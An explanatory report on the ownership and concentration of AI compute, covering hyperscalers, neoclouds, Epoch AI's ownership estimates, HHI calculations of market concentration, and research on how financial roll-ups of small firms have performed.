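# Consolidation of AI compute and AI-service providers under common ownership

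## What are AI compute and service providers, and what does it mean to consolidate them?

AI compute is the computing capacity of the specialised chips that companies use to train and run artificial-intelligence models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, depend heavily on compute but rent most of theirs. Their suppliers range from Microsoft and Amazon to companies a few years old that do little except rent out chips. AI-service providers are firms that sell work done with or around AI models, such as running models for others, IT support, or testing and monitoring. The industry consolidates when one owner acquires several businesses of either kind, which leaves fewer people in control of the machines and staff, even though these may stay where they were.

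Many of these firms are small enough for a rich buyer to acquire one after another. How much of the world's AI capacity could such a buyer gather, and does serial buying usually work? What happens to security and quality of service after a purchase? Would competition authorities, or the people who check that AI systems are safe, be able to notice?

### From chip to customer

The supply chain for AI compute begins with the companies that design the chips. The best known is Nvidia, whose graphics processing units (GPUs) many AI developers use. Google designs a rival chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and Amazon and AMD have their own. Designers mostly outsource manufacturing to specialist companies, chiefly TSMC of Taiwan. The finished chips often go next to assemblers, who build them into servers. This step makes ownership harder to trace. *AI Chip Owners*, the research group Epoch AI's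 public database of who holds the world's AI chips, relies largely on chip vendors' reported revenue, and a vendor may record a sale when it delivers chips to an assembler, well before they reach the company that will run them.

Discussions of compute often use two units, H100-equivalents and megawatts. H100-equivalents express the rated speed of any chip as a number of Nvidia H100 chips. To calculate them, Epoch AI divides the chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure ignores memory and networking, which also affect how much useful work a chip does. The size of a data centre is usually given as its electrical power in megawatts. A whole site draws roughly twice the rated power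 of its chips, because the servers and the building also need electricity.

Servers need a building with a very large power supply, and the company that owns the building need not develop any AI. SB Energy, a unit of the Japanese group SoftBank, is one such landlord. In August 2026, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for a campus that SB Energy is building on the site of a former uranium processing plant in Ohio (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). SB Energy will own and operate the campus and plans to build a power plant to supply it. Few companies can take on a lease of that size. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of who does what in AI supply chains, notes that high leasing costs often restrict data-centre access to large corporations, which limits the independence of smaller ones.

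Cloud companies fill data centers with servers and rent out the computing over the internet. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes the common arrangement: customers pay for GPU time by the hour, minute or second, and separately for storage and network traffic. Large customers instead sign multi-year contracts. The biggest cloud companies are among the hyperscalers, the US technology companies that together own most of the world's AI compute: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Some writers leave out Oracle, and others use the word only for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Microsoft is a typical hyperscaler, since it rents out AI chips through its Azure cloud as one product among many and also runs its own AI products on chips it owns.

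A neocloud is a cloud company built mainly to rent out AI chips, and CoreWeave is the largest. According to Computer Weekly's *Neoclouds*, these firms started by buying or leasing GPUs from Nvidia and selling the use of them in smaller bundles. Some, such as the Australian company Iren, formerly a bitcoin miner called Iris Energy, came from cryptocurrency mining, where they already had processors and power connections. Neoclouds have since added software, often through partners. Many give customers direct access to the hardware, without the software layer hyperscalers use to divide one machine among several customers. This makes the chips faster to work with.

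Hyperscalers also rent capacity from neoclouds. Microsoft rents from Nscale, a neocloud, and resells some of that capacity, so a Microsoft customer's program may run on a chip in an Nscale data centre. Meta has signed contracts to rent from both CoreWeave and Google.

Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic need compute to train new models and to run them for users, which is called inference. AI-service providers support the development and use of models. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) names Scale AI, which sources and supplies the data that developers use to train and customise models. Such a firm owns little hardware. Its value lies in its staff, its contracts and its access to clients' data and systems, so a buyer of service firms acquires something quite different from a buyer of neoclouds. The businesses that build applications on the models, and the people and organisations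 that use them, are at the end of the supply chain.

One company often plays several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, sells models to other firms and operates a chatbot. Nvidia sells the chips for the Ohio campus, is buying a stake in SB Energy, and has reportedly agreed to cover the landlord's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant is found.

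### Owning chips, using them, and deciding who may use them

The owner of a chip can sell it or borrow against it, and bears the loss when a newer model makes it less valuable. A contract can give someone else the right to use the chip for as long as the contract lasts. The company that operates the chip usually decides which customers to admit, refuse or cut off, but contracts can limit that power or give part of it to another party.

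These are easy to confuse because a few companies have held all of them at once. Before the rocket company SpaceX acquired it, Elon Musk's xAI was the only major stand-alone AI developer that owned most of the compute it used, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI has relied mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly on Amazon and Google. Both have since added suppliers. *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity* (Dina, 2026) reported a six-year contract between OpenAI and a much smaller provider. Anthropic now also buys from Microsoft, SpaceX and the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda.

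Epoch AI counts chips by who owns them, not who uses them. When a developer rents chips from a cloud company, Epoch AI counts them as the cloud company's. An estimate of Google's compute therefore includes chips that Google rents to outside customers such as Anthropic, and is a poor guide to how much its own research division, Google DeepMind, can use. Epoch AI assigns ownership without strict legal criteria, because a data centre developer or a group of outside investors sometimes owns a cluster jointly with the technology company whose name is on it. Even a cluster with a single owner may be security for a loan, which gives the lender a claim on the chips if the owner stops paying.

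Contracts for using compute also differ. Under a cloud agreement, the supplier runs the machines and sells a service; under an equipment lease, the customer rents the equipment for a fixed term. Anthropic has both. It has five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom for TPU capacity, which neither party can cancel except in a default, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a report on Anthropic's draft prospectus. Anthropic does not own the leased chips, but the leases give the owner less power to take them away. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* describes Anthropic Direct, the plan behind such leases, in which partners supply the land and electricity and run the data centre day to day, while Anthropic leases the compute. Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also competitors, and it gave investors a reason for wanting this arrangement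 when it warned that its business could suffer if third parties "curtailed, repriced, or terminated" its access.

In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to supply Anthropic with capacity from Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI had built to train its own model, Grok. Musk then wrote that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) pointed out that the press release contained no such clause and that it was unclear whether the contract did. SpaceX may not need one, because its prospectus, quoted by the software developer and AI writer Willison (2026), says either party may terminate the agreements on 90 days' notice. Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease that could then be cancelled on 90 days' notice, and Gizmodo quoted him as saying that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's". The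 deal has since grown, and *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the periods in which neither side can leave end in January and March 2027. After that, SpaceX can withdraw the chips without showing that Anthropic has done anything wrong, whereas Broadcom, which also leases capacity to Anthropic, must wait for its leases to run out.

A company can also make many of the decisions about compute it doesn't own. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, drawing on reporting by The Information, describes how OpenAI tried to build its own sites in 2025 and found that lenders offered materially better terms when a more creditworthy tenant, such as Oracle, signed the lease. For a site in Milam County, Texas, OpenAI and SoftBank agreed that SB Energy would build and own the campus while OpenAI controlled the design, including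 how the chips are grouped, connected, cooled and powered. This lets OpenAI shape the hardware for years ahead.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of how communities might share AI resources, describes compute as "trivial to meter and to deny," meaning that an operator can easily measure what each customer uses and shut a customer out. This also lets cloud companies serve governments as record keepers and enforcers, for instance by applying export controls to foreign customers. Whoever buys a cloud company acquires these powers along with its machines.

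The buyer also takes on the provider's commitments, so it does not immediately get free use of everything the provider runs. A neocloud may own some chips, lease others and rent its buildings, and it may have sold much of its capacity years in advance. Anthropic's contracts with Nscale and Lambda run into 2033 and 2034. An acquirer who wanted either firm's chips for its own models would have to honour those contracts until they expire or negotiate a way out.

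### Buying rivals, buying suppliers, and roll-ups

A horizontal acquisition is the purchase of a rival that sells much the same thing to much the same customers. If one neocloud buys another, customers have one fewer alternative supplier when they negotiate. A vertical acquisition is the purchase of a supplier or a customer, as when a cloud company buys its data-centre landlord or a model developer buys a cloud company. It leaves the number of competitors at each step of the supply chain unchanged, but it can harm the buyer's rivals if they depend on the acquired firm, because the new owner can charge them more or serve them last.

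Because companies in this industry play several roles, one purchase can be both vertical and horizontal. If Microsoft bought Nscale, for example, the deal would be vertical because Nscale supplies capacity to Microsoft, and horizontal because both firms rent Nvidia chips to Anthropic.

A roll-up is a strategy of buying many small firms in one fragmented industry and combining them under one owner. The American Economic Liberties Project's *The Roll-Up Economy* (2022), a report by a US group that campaigns against monopoly, describes roll-ups of doctors' practices, nursing homes and independent sellers on Amazon's marketplace. The buyer is often a private-equity fund, which acquires companies to sell them later at a profit, but it can also be a listed company or a start-up. A fund's first purchase in an industry is neither horizontal nor vertical, because the fund had no business there before.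 Each later purchase of a similar firm is horizontal, though it may be too small to attract attention. The group criticises roll-ups but accepts that some motives, such as efficiency from scale, can improve a product. It objects to buyers who want the size in order to raise prices or squeeze workers and suppliers.

The AI industry is fragmented enough for the strategy. Epoch AI lists CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, and says there are at least dozens more neoclouds. AI-service providers probably resemble the older cases more closely than neoclouds do, because a small service firm consists mostly of people and contracts, like a medical practice. Even a modest neocloud has expensive chips and often the debt that paid for them.

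A purchase changes a firm's owner at once. Integrating the firm's systems, staff, contracts and rules with the buyer's is separate work that can take years, and some buyers never attempt it. Ten firms with one owner may still run ten networks under ten sets of security rules, and a customer of one may not know that the same company owns the other nine.

### Two meanings of "common ownership"

Lawyers and journalists often say that companies are under common ownership when one parent owns all or a controlling share of each. The parent can appoint their directors, set their prices, move chips from one to another or merge them. Competition economists more often use the phrase when an investor holds minority stakes in several competing firms, each with its own management. They are concerned about incentives, because an investor who profits from all the rivals gains little when one wins customers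 by undercutting another.

Microsoft fits the economists' description because it invested heavily in OpenAI and then backed OpenAI's direct competitor, Anthropic. Fortune (2026) also lists Amazon, Google and Nvidia as Anthropic backers. A minority stake does not let any of these companies run Anthropic as a parent would, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft can also influence it because they supply its compute and sell its models to their own cloud customers. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) adds that the cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which could affect how much compute they allot to it. Anthropic told investors that the three companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. Companies disclose such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and the warning is not evidence that any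 supplier has held compute back.

The two kinds of common owner differ in their control over compute. An investor that owns 10% of each of five neoclouds may learn a good deal about their business and may prefer that they not compete too hard on price, but it cannot move chips between them. A parent that owns all five can, as far as their customer contracts allow.

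## How concentrated is the ownership of AI compute today?

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate covers chips that Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei have sold since the start of 2022. In its newsletter, Epoch AI rounded these shares to about two-thirds and about 60%, which probably better reflects the precision of the evidence.

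Google alone owns about a quarter of AI compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), it holds around 5 million H100-equivalents, almost 4 million of them its own TPUs. In-house chips account for much of the five companies' lead. The five own only about 60% of Nvidia's chips by computing power, but Google owned every TPU sold through 2025, and Amazon owned all of its Trainium chips.

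Chinese companies together held just over 5%, about as much as Oracle. That figure excludes chips smuggled into China in breach of US export controls, which Epoch AI estimates at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. Including them would raise the Chinese share to between 7% and 13%.

These shares are for the end of 2025, and the stock of AI compute has grown a great deal since. Epoch AI reported in November that Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is about a tenth of all the AI compute sold worldwide up to the end of 2025.

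### How Epoch AI estimates who owns what

No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI infers ownership from company accounts and analysts' reports. For Nvidia's chips, it starts with Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that half among the companies using estimates from Bloomberg's analysts and the research firm Omdia, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. For example, analysts had put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. At the same share in 2025, Nvidia chips would have taken up a shrinking part of Meta's budget during a rapid AI expansion. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised its 2025 estimate to about 13%. It also adjusts for hyperscalers paying roughly 5–10% less for servers than neoclouds do, which means their money buys 3–6% more chips than the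 average price would imply.

Epoch AI repeats the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reports the median and a range containing 90% of the results. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives ranges of 4.25 to 5.85 million H100-equivalents for Google and 1.87 to 2.84 million for Meta. Epoch AI is less sure of its figures for Oracle, which few analysts have covered.

CoreWeave is easier to measure because it is a listed company that reports its power capacity. It ended 2024 with 250,000 GPUs drawing 360 megawatts, and it had 850 megawatts a year later. Epoch AI estimates from the power each chip generation needs that CoreWeave was running about 781,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Chips it had bought but could not yet plug in bring the total to about 852,000. As a check, Epoch AI used typical rental prices to estimate the fleet's 2025 revenue at $4.9 billion,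 close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

### The "Other" category

About a quarter of the compute from Nvidia chips, or 3.3 million H100-equivalents, belongs to owners that Epoch AI does not list separately. Epoch AI thinks neoclouds are the most important group among them. Others are companies that buy chips for their own use, such as Tesla, and scientific bodies such as the US national laboratories. The category also includes "sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's term for computing capacity that governments outside the US promote for national reasons. These projects brought in about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Companies own most of them, so many are neoclouds with government support.

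A buyer of small providers would find most of its targets in this part of the industry, which has the poorest data. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the US and Europe combined. If that refers to compute, those 15 share less than about 850,000 H100-equivalents. But Epoch AI thinks neoclouds may own most of the 3.3 million. In that case, providers that are even smaller or based elsewhere, such as in Asia, must own at least another 800,000.

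Revenue figures are inconclusive. Synergy Research Group's *Neoclouds Currently Growing by Over 200% per Year* forecast total neocloud revenue of more than $23 billion for 2025, which would give CoreWeave a little over a fifth. That share is hard to reconcile with CoreWeave being larger than its next 15 rivals combined, partly because Synergy counts OpenAI as the largest neocloud.

### Measuring concentration with the HHI

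Competition authorities often summarise concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. It is the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares, in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, which gives large firms far more weight than small ones. A market with one firm scores 10,000, and a market of a hundred firms with 1% each scores 100. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

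Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) lists Epoch AI's figures for each of the five hyperscalers. The shares below assume a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's estimate of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025.

| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% | 625 |
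| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | about 2.25 million | 11% | 121 |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% | 25 |
| CoreWeave | about 852,000 | 4.3% | 18 |
| xAI | about 550,000 | 2.8% | 8 |
| All others | about 4.4 million | 22% | at most about 40 |

The squared shares of the named owners add up to about 1,260. The remaining 22% adds little because small shares contribute very little once squared. Even if all Chinese companies were a single owner and everyone else held 1% each, the total would be only about 1,300. About eight equal owners would produce a similar index. US authorities treat markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated and those between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated, so chip ownership is in the lower half of the moderate range. Uncertainty about Google matters more than uncertainty about all the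 small owners, since the index would be about 1,170 at one end of Epoch AI's range for Google and 1,370 at the other.

A merger of two firms with percentage shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2ab, because their contribution goes from a² + b² to (a + b)². If Microsoft bought CoreWeave, the index would rise by 2 × 17.5 × 4.3, or about 150 points. A merger of Google and Amazon would add 625 points and take the index past 1,800. A merger of two neoclouds with 1% each would add only 2 points.

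When a firm buys several small competitors of equal size, each purchase raises the index by more than the last because the buyer has grown. If a firm with 1% of the market buys nine others of the same size, the first deal raises the index by 2 points, the next by 4, and the last by 18, for a total of 90. Merger law determines whether such deals are counted together or one at a time, and how large an increase is treated as suspect.

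### Which market?

An HHI is useful only if the market it measures contains the products a customer could choose between. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economics paper on concentration along the AI supply chain, reviews research in which defining the market differently reversed the result. One study found that concentration in US product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally.

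It is doubtful that the whole stock of chips counts as a market, since customers could not rent many of them. Meta had no cloud business in 2025, although it may begin to sell capacity. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served its cloud division. Some of that half is not for rent because it runs Google's own Gemini models for business customers.

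Cloud services are a more conventional market, and Akimitsu calculates an HHI of 1,410 for them, equivalent to about seven equal firms. This is slightly above the index for chip ownership but below 1,800. However, cloud companies also sell storage, databases and ordinary computing. A company may be strong in those but have few AI chips to offer, or, like CoreWeave, be strong in AI chips but not in the other services.

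For someone renting chips to train or run a model, the most relevant market is AI capacity open to outside customers. No published index covers it, but Epoch AI's estimates allow a rough calculation that leaves out Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies and counts half of Google's chips. The HHI would be about 1,840 if Microsoft and Amazon rented out all their chips and half of the 3.3 million H100-equivalents in the "Other" category were also for rent. It would be about 1,110 if Microsoft and Amazon rented out only half of their chips and everything in "Other" was for rent in small lots. The market could be highly concentrated or only barely moderately concentrated, depending on facts the companies have not disclosed.

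Resale further complicates the calculation. In early 2026 CoreWeave earned 45% of its revenue from one customer and 20% from another, and Epoch AI is almost certain that these were Microsoft and OpenAI. A smaller customer may therefore find that Microsoft already has much of CoreWeave's capacity.

The market looks different again for a developer that needs a very large number of chips in one place. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 405B, one of the largest models of its day, on 16,000 H100s. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, later reached about 700,000 H100-equivalents and cost about $35 billion. That is over four-fifths as much compute as CoreWeave's whole fleet had at the end of 2025.

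Few companies own sites of this size. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX do, and Oracle supplies the chips for OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas. No reliable index of concentration exists, because Epoch AI's catalogue of large sites covers only a minority of the world's compute and there is no agreed minimum size for a site that can train a leading model. The choice of minimum could change the result. Five equal owners would give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of 2,000, which is highly concentrated, but a sixth equal owner would lower it to about 1,670, which is below that level.

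### Owners and users

Epoch AI tracks the use of compute separately from its ownership. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimated how much compute the leading US developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference, whether they owned or rented the chips. It refers to the former xAI as SpaceXAI.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% range |
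|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The range for OpenAI is fairly narrow because the company disclosed its total power capacity, 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch AI converted into a number of chips. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI had to guess how Google divides its chips between research, advertising, other products and cloud customers. It estimates that DeepMind used 46% of Google's working chips, with a range of 32% to 67%. OpenAI may have had more compute than DeepMind, even though OpenAI rented nearly all of its compute and Google owns more than anyone else.

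Converting these figures into shares requires an estimate of how many of the world's chips were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) starts from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 and allows for installation time. A three-month delay leaves about 16 million in operation, and a six-month delay about 12 million. On that basis, OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute, and the five developers together probably used less than half. The later estimates in the table are consistent with this. Their middle values add up to about 6.1 million, which is 38% of 16 million or 51% of 12 million. The 51% figure is probably too high, because a longer delay would also reduce the estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta.

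The rest runs models from smaller developers and systems that recommend posts and advertisements, among other things. It is uncertain how long this share will remain so large. OpenAI and Anthropic together used an estimated 15–20% of working compute at the end of 2025, and both were growing faster than the industry. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's stock tripled, their share would reach 40% in about two and a half years. Use could then become much more concentrated even without acquisitions among chip owners.

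Developers could also become large owners. In April 2026, Epoch AI expected Anthropic to buy 10–20% of that year's TPU production, because Broadcom had reported $21 billion of orders from Anthropic. But Anthropic leases TPU capacity from Broadcom, so at least some of those chips may still count as another company's.

### Does a share of such a fast-growing stock matter?

One objection to using these shares as a guide to market power is that the stock of compute changes too quickly. The world's AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of what existed at the end of the year was less than a year old. At that growth rate, a newcomer with money and electricity could catch up without taking chips from anyone. If the stock tripled again and the five hyperscalers bought only half of the new chips, their share would fall from 71% to 57% in a single year.

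Ownership of AI compute became more concentrated over the period for which figures exist, even though rapid growth gave rivals of the largest owners a chance to gain share. The five companies' share rose from 63% to 71% while the total stock at least tripled, so they must have taken between 71% and 75% of all the compute added.

More recent evidence is mixed. Nvidia reported that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026, and Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the five companies' share of Nvidia's data-centre sales to 53%, from more than 55% over the previous year. But Epoch AI also finds that the growth of new capacity has slowed, from about sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold since, which means that existing holdings will remain a larger part of the total for longer.

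The price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI links this to tight supply and large purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic. Both would raise prices even in a market with many owners. Similarly, economists cited by Akimitsu say that a high HHI can mean that efficient firms have won customers, and that the reason for a rise in the index has to be judged market by market.

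A company's future share of AI compute depends on its access to new chips, and chip supply is far more concentrated than chip ownership. Akimitsu calculates an HHI of 4,174 for the high-speed memory that AI chips need, which three companies make, and 8,100 for advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor in one unit. When such parts run short, a chip designer has to decide which customers to supply first. Hyperscalers have an advantage because of their size, but Nvidia invests in neoclouds to prevent a few powerful buyers from dominating its market. This may give smaller owners better access to new chips than their current holdings suggest.

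## How does a roll-up make money, and why do so many fail?

The smallest owners of AI compute barely affect measures of concentration, but they are the natural targets of a roll-up. Buyers usually price a private firm as a multiple of its yearly profit, so a firm that earns $2 million a year might sell for $10 million, or five times profit. Large companies tend to sell for higher multiples than small ones. An owner who buys many small firms at a low multiple therefore gains if investors then value the group at a higher one, even if none of the firms improves. Financiers call this multiple arbitrage.

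Small firms sell at lower multiples than large ones partly because they are riskier and attract fewer buyers. A small firm may depend on its founder or a handful of customers, and a fund can spend almost as much on lawyers and accountants for a $10 million purchase as for a $100 million one. A group of ten such firms suffers less from the loss of any single customer, and it is large enough to attract more lenders and perhaps to sell shares to the public. Part of the group's higher multiple reflects this lower risk, and the rest depends on how optimistic investors are at the time. Willing sellers have also been plentiful. The American Economic Liberties Project wrote in 2022 that Baby Boomers owned about half of US businesses and cited an expectation that 60% would sell within ten years.

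### The gain and the loss in one example

Suppose a buyer pays five times annual profit for ten firms that each earn $2 million a year. It borrows $60 million of the $100 million price, and its owners put in the other $40 million. The table shows what happens to the owners' $40 million in a good outcome and a bad one.

| | At purchase | Investors pay 10 times profit | Profit falls 20%, multiple returns to 5 |
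|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit | $20m | $20m | $16m |
| Value of the group | $100m | $200m | $80m |
| Debt | $60m | $60m | $60m |
| Owners' stake | $40m | $140m | $20m |

Debt magnifies both results. If the owners had paid the whole $100 million themselves, they would have doubled their money in the good case and lost a fifth of it in the bad one. With the loan, they make 3.5 times their money or lose half. At 8%, the group also owes $4.8 million a year in interest, which is about a quarter of its profit at the start and 30% after profit falls. Loan agreements often cap debt as a multiple of profit. Here that multiple rises from 3 to 3.75, so the group could break its agreement without missing a payment.

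In the good case, the ten firms earn exactly what they earned before. The whole $100 million gain comes from investors paying a higher multiple, and whoever pays it takes over the risk. If an investor buys the owners' stake for $140 million, and profit then drops by a fifth and the multiple returns to five, the investor has $20 million left, a loss of 86%. The people who assembled the group may have sold their stake long before then.

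A group that trades at ten times profit has a strong reason to keep buying. Each further firm costs $10 million and adds $20 million to the group's value, and the group can pay in shares instead of cash. But the purchases have to grow with the group. To expand by half each year through acquisitions alone, the ten-firm group must buy five firms in the first year, seven or eight in the second and eleven in the third. Meanwhile, other buyers with the same plan bid up prices. If the original ten firms had cost eight times profit, the gain on them would have been $40 million instead of $100 million. If the group's multiple then falls below the multiple sellers ask, every purchase paid for in shares makes existing shareholders poorer, and the growth that justified the high valuation stops.

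### Savings that need no higher price

Some combinations do make the firms more profitable. If the ten firms cut costs by $3 million a year by sharing accountants, software licences and insurance, profit rises to $23 million. At five times profit, the group is then worth $115 million, and the owners' $40 million becomes $55 million without a higher multiple.

A group of neoclouds could use one firm's idle chips to serve another's overflow, and might borrow more cheaply than its members could alone. It might also get a discount on hardware. Epoch AI estimates that hyperscalers pay 5–10% less for servers than neoclouds do, which suggests how large the discount could become, though ten small neoclouds together would still be a minor customer of Nvidia. Sharing chips requires compatible networks, scheduling software and customer contracts. The owner pays for making these compatible upfront and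 gets the savings later, if customers stay.

Higher prices can raise profit just as lower costs can. A company that buys most of the IT-support firms in one city may be able to charge more, and the extra margin will look the same in its accounts as a gain in efficiency. The American Economic Liberties Project argues that heavy debt pushes owners to raise prices and cut wages when interest rates go up. This follows from the arithmetic above, since an owner who must pay $4.8 million in interest every year has less time to wait for cost savings.

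### How roll-ups have performed on the stock market

Most of the measured evidence comes from US initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company sells shares to the public for the first time. Unlike private roll-ups, listed companies publish accounts and have a daily share price. *The IPO Roll-Up as a Play on Arbitrage*, in Mergers & Acquisitions, describes a kind of offering that became common in the 1990s. A sponsor group formed for the purpose chose the managers, lined up small firms and merged them at the same moment as the share offering, creating a sizeable company almost overnight.

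*Corporate Governance, Incentives, and Industry Consolidations* (Brown, Dittmar and Servaes, 2005) examines 47 of these offerings from 1994 to 1998. The new companies were in services, construction and the wholesale of durable goods. Their shares did badly in the following years, but their operations were about as profitable as those of comparable firms. Investors had paid too much at the start, buying what the example would call an ordinary business at ten times profit.

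Roll-ups did better when the founders of the combined firms stayed. The University of Michigan's *Consolidating companies do better if founders stay involved* (2004) reports that each extra percentage point of board seats held by founders was associated with a long-run share return 2.8 percentage points higher, and each extra point of founder ownership with a return 1.9 points higher. Roll-ups with more founder involvement also made better acquisitions later and lost fewer top managers. Those in which the sponsor held a larger stake did worse, which the researchers attributed to sponsors' excessive pay.

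On a ten-seat board, replacing one outsider with a founder would correspond to 28 points of extra return, which is a lot to infer from 47 companies. Founders also know better than anyone whether their business is about to do well, and those who expect good years have more reason to keep their shares. Some of the link between founders and returns may therefore reflect founders' foresight rather than their work.

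Tiryakioglu's doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, *Industry consolidating IPOs*, found the same positive link between founders' ownership and share returns as Brown and his colleagues, but a negative link with operating performance, where they had found a positive one. It also compared 58 instant roll-ups from 1994 to 1999 with 55 "build-ups", companies that had consolidated their industry more gradually before going public between 1983 and 1999. Over three years the roll-ups did significantly worse than both the stock market and the build-ups, whose returns were about the same as the market's. This suggests that the problem was more the merging of unrelated companies on the day they went public than consolidation itself. However, the two groups come from partly different periods, and the roll-ups are concentrated in a few years of unusually high share prices.

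The results are less bleak in a larger sample. *Growth Capital-backed IPOs* (Ritter, 2015) identified 264 roll-ups among US offerings from 1980 to 2012. It counted any company whose prospectus described repeated acquisitions in one industry as an important part of its plan. The table gives average three-year returns, measured from the first day's closing price. The last column compares each company with a listed firm of similar size and ratio of accounting value to market value.

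| Roll-up offerings | Number | Average return | Against the market | Against similar firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backed by an investment fund | 143 | 56.3% | +13.7 points | +27.4 points |
| Without such a fund | 121 | −9.3% | −59.8 points | −24.0 points |
| All | 264 | 26.2% | −20.0 points | +3.8 points |

On average, roll-ups lagged the market but did slightly better than similar companies. Ritter traces much of his disagreement with Brown and his colleagues to their narrower definition, which required small firms to merge into an empty company at the moment of the offering. A fund backed only 5 of their 47 companies, compared with 143 of Ritter's 264. Brown and his colleagues use "sponsor" for the promoter who arranges the merger and takes a stake in return, while Ritter uses it for a fund that has put its own investors' money into the company. Promoters may harm roll-ups even if funds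 choose good ones or improve them.

These averages depend heavily on which companies a researcher includes. Bethel and Krigman, whose earlier work Ritter reviews, found that 185 roll-ups from the 1990s lost an average of 26.9% over two years. The companies on Ritter's own list for the same years gained an average of 21.9%, though 168 companies are on both lists. A single firm can also change the result. The 28 roll-ups that came from buyout funds trailed their comparison firms by 47.5 percentage points, but one comparison firm had risen by more than 1,900%, and without its rise the roll-ups would have led by about 20 points.

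Some evidence is more favorable to roll-ups. *The Performance of Roll‐Up Initial Public Offerings* (Johnston and Madura, 2002) found that they did less badly in the long run than other new listings, and suggested that economies of scale and a degree of monopoly power might explain the difference. The American Economic Liberties Project, a critic of the strategy, cites several studies in which frequent acquirers earned high returns for shareholders. Companies that keep buying for many years are mostly those whose earlier purchases worked, so part of that correlation is survivorship bias.

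In Ritter's data, the roughly 18% of roll-ups that bought nothing in their first year as public companies later did better than the rest. Even among the strongest offerings in his sample, those backed by growth-minded funds, companies that made an acquisition in the first year trailed similar firms by about 21 percentage points over the next three years. Tiryakioglu found that roll-ups' share prices rose before they announced acquisitions and fell afterwards, and concluded that managers timed their purchases to follow good periods. A company can buy more with its shares when they are expensive, so acquiring at that moment makes sense for the company but is a bad sign for anyone who holds the shares afterwards.

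All of these studies measure the returns of people who bought shares once the company was public. They leave out roll-ups that stayed private, as well as the profit of those who assembled a group at five times earnings and sold it at ten. The industries they cover also differ from AI compute and services. Of Ritter's 264 companies, 56 were healthcare operators and only 17 were software firms, which are probably the closest to AI-service providers.

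### Endurance and the counting of customers

Acquisitions can conceal a decline in a company's existing business. If a group's existing firms lose 5% of their sales in a year and the group buys others whose sales equal 20% of its own, it reports growth of 15%. When the purchases stop, its sales fall by 5% a year, even though its firms are shrinking no faster than before. An outsider can detect this only if the company reports growth from acquisitions separately from growth in its existing business, which financiers call organic growth.

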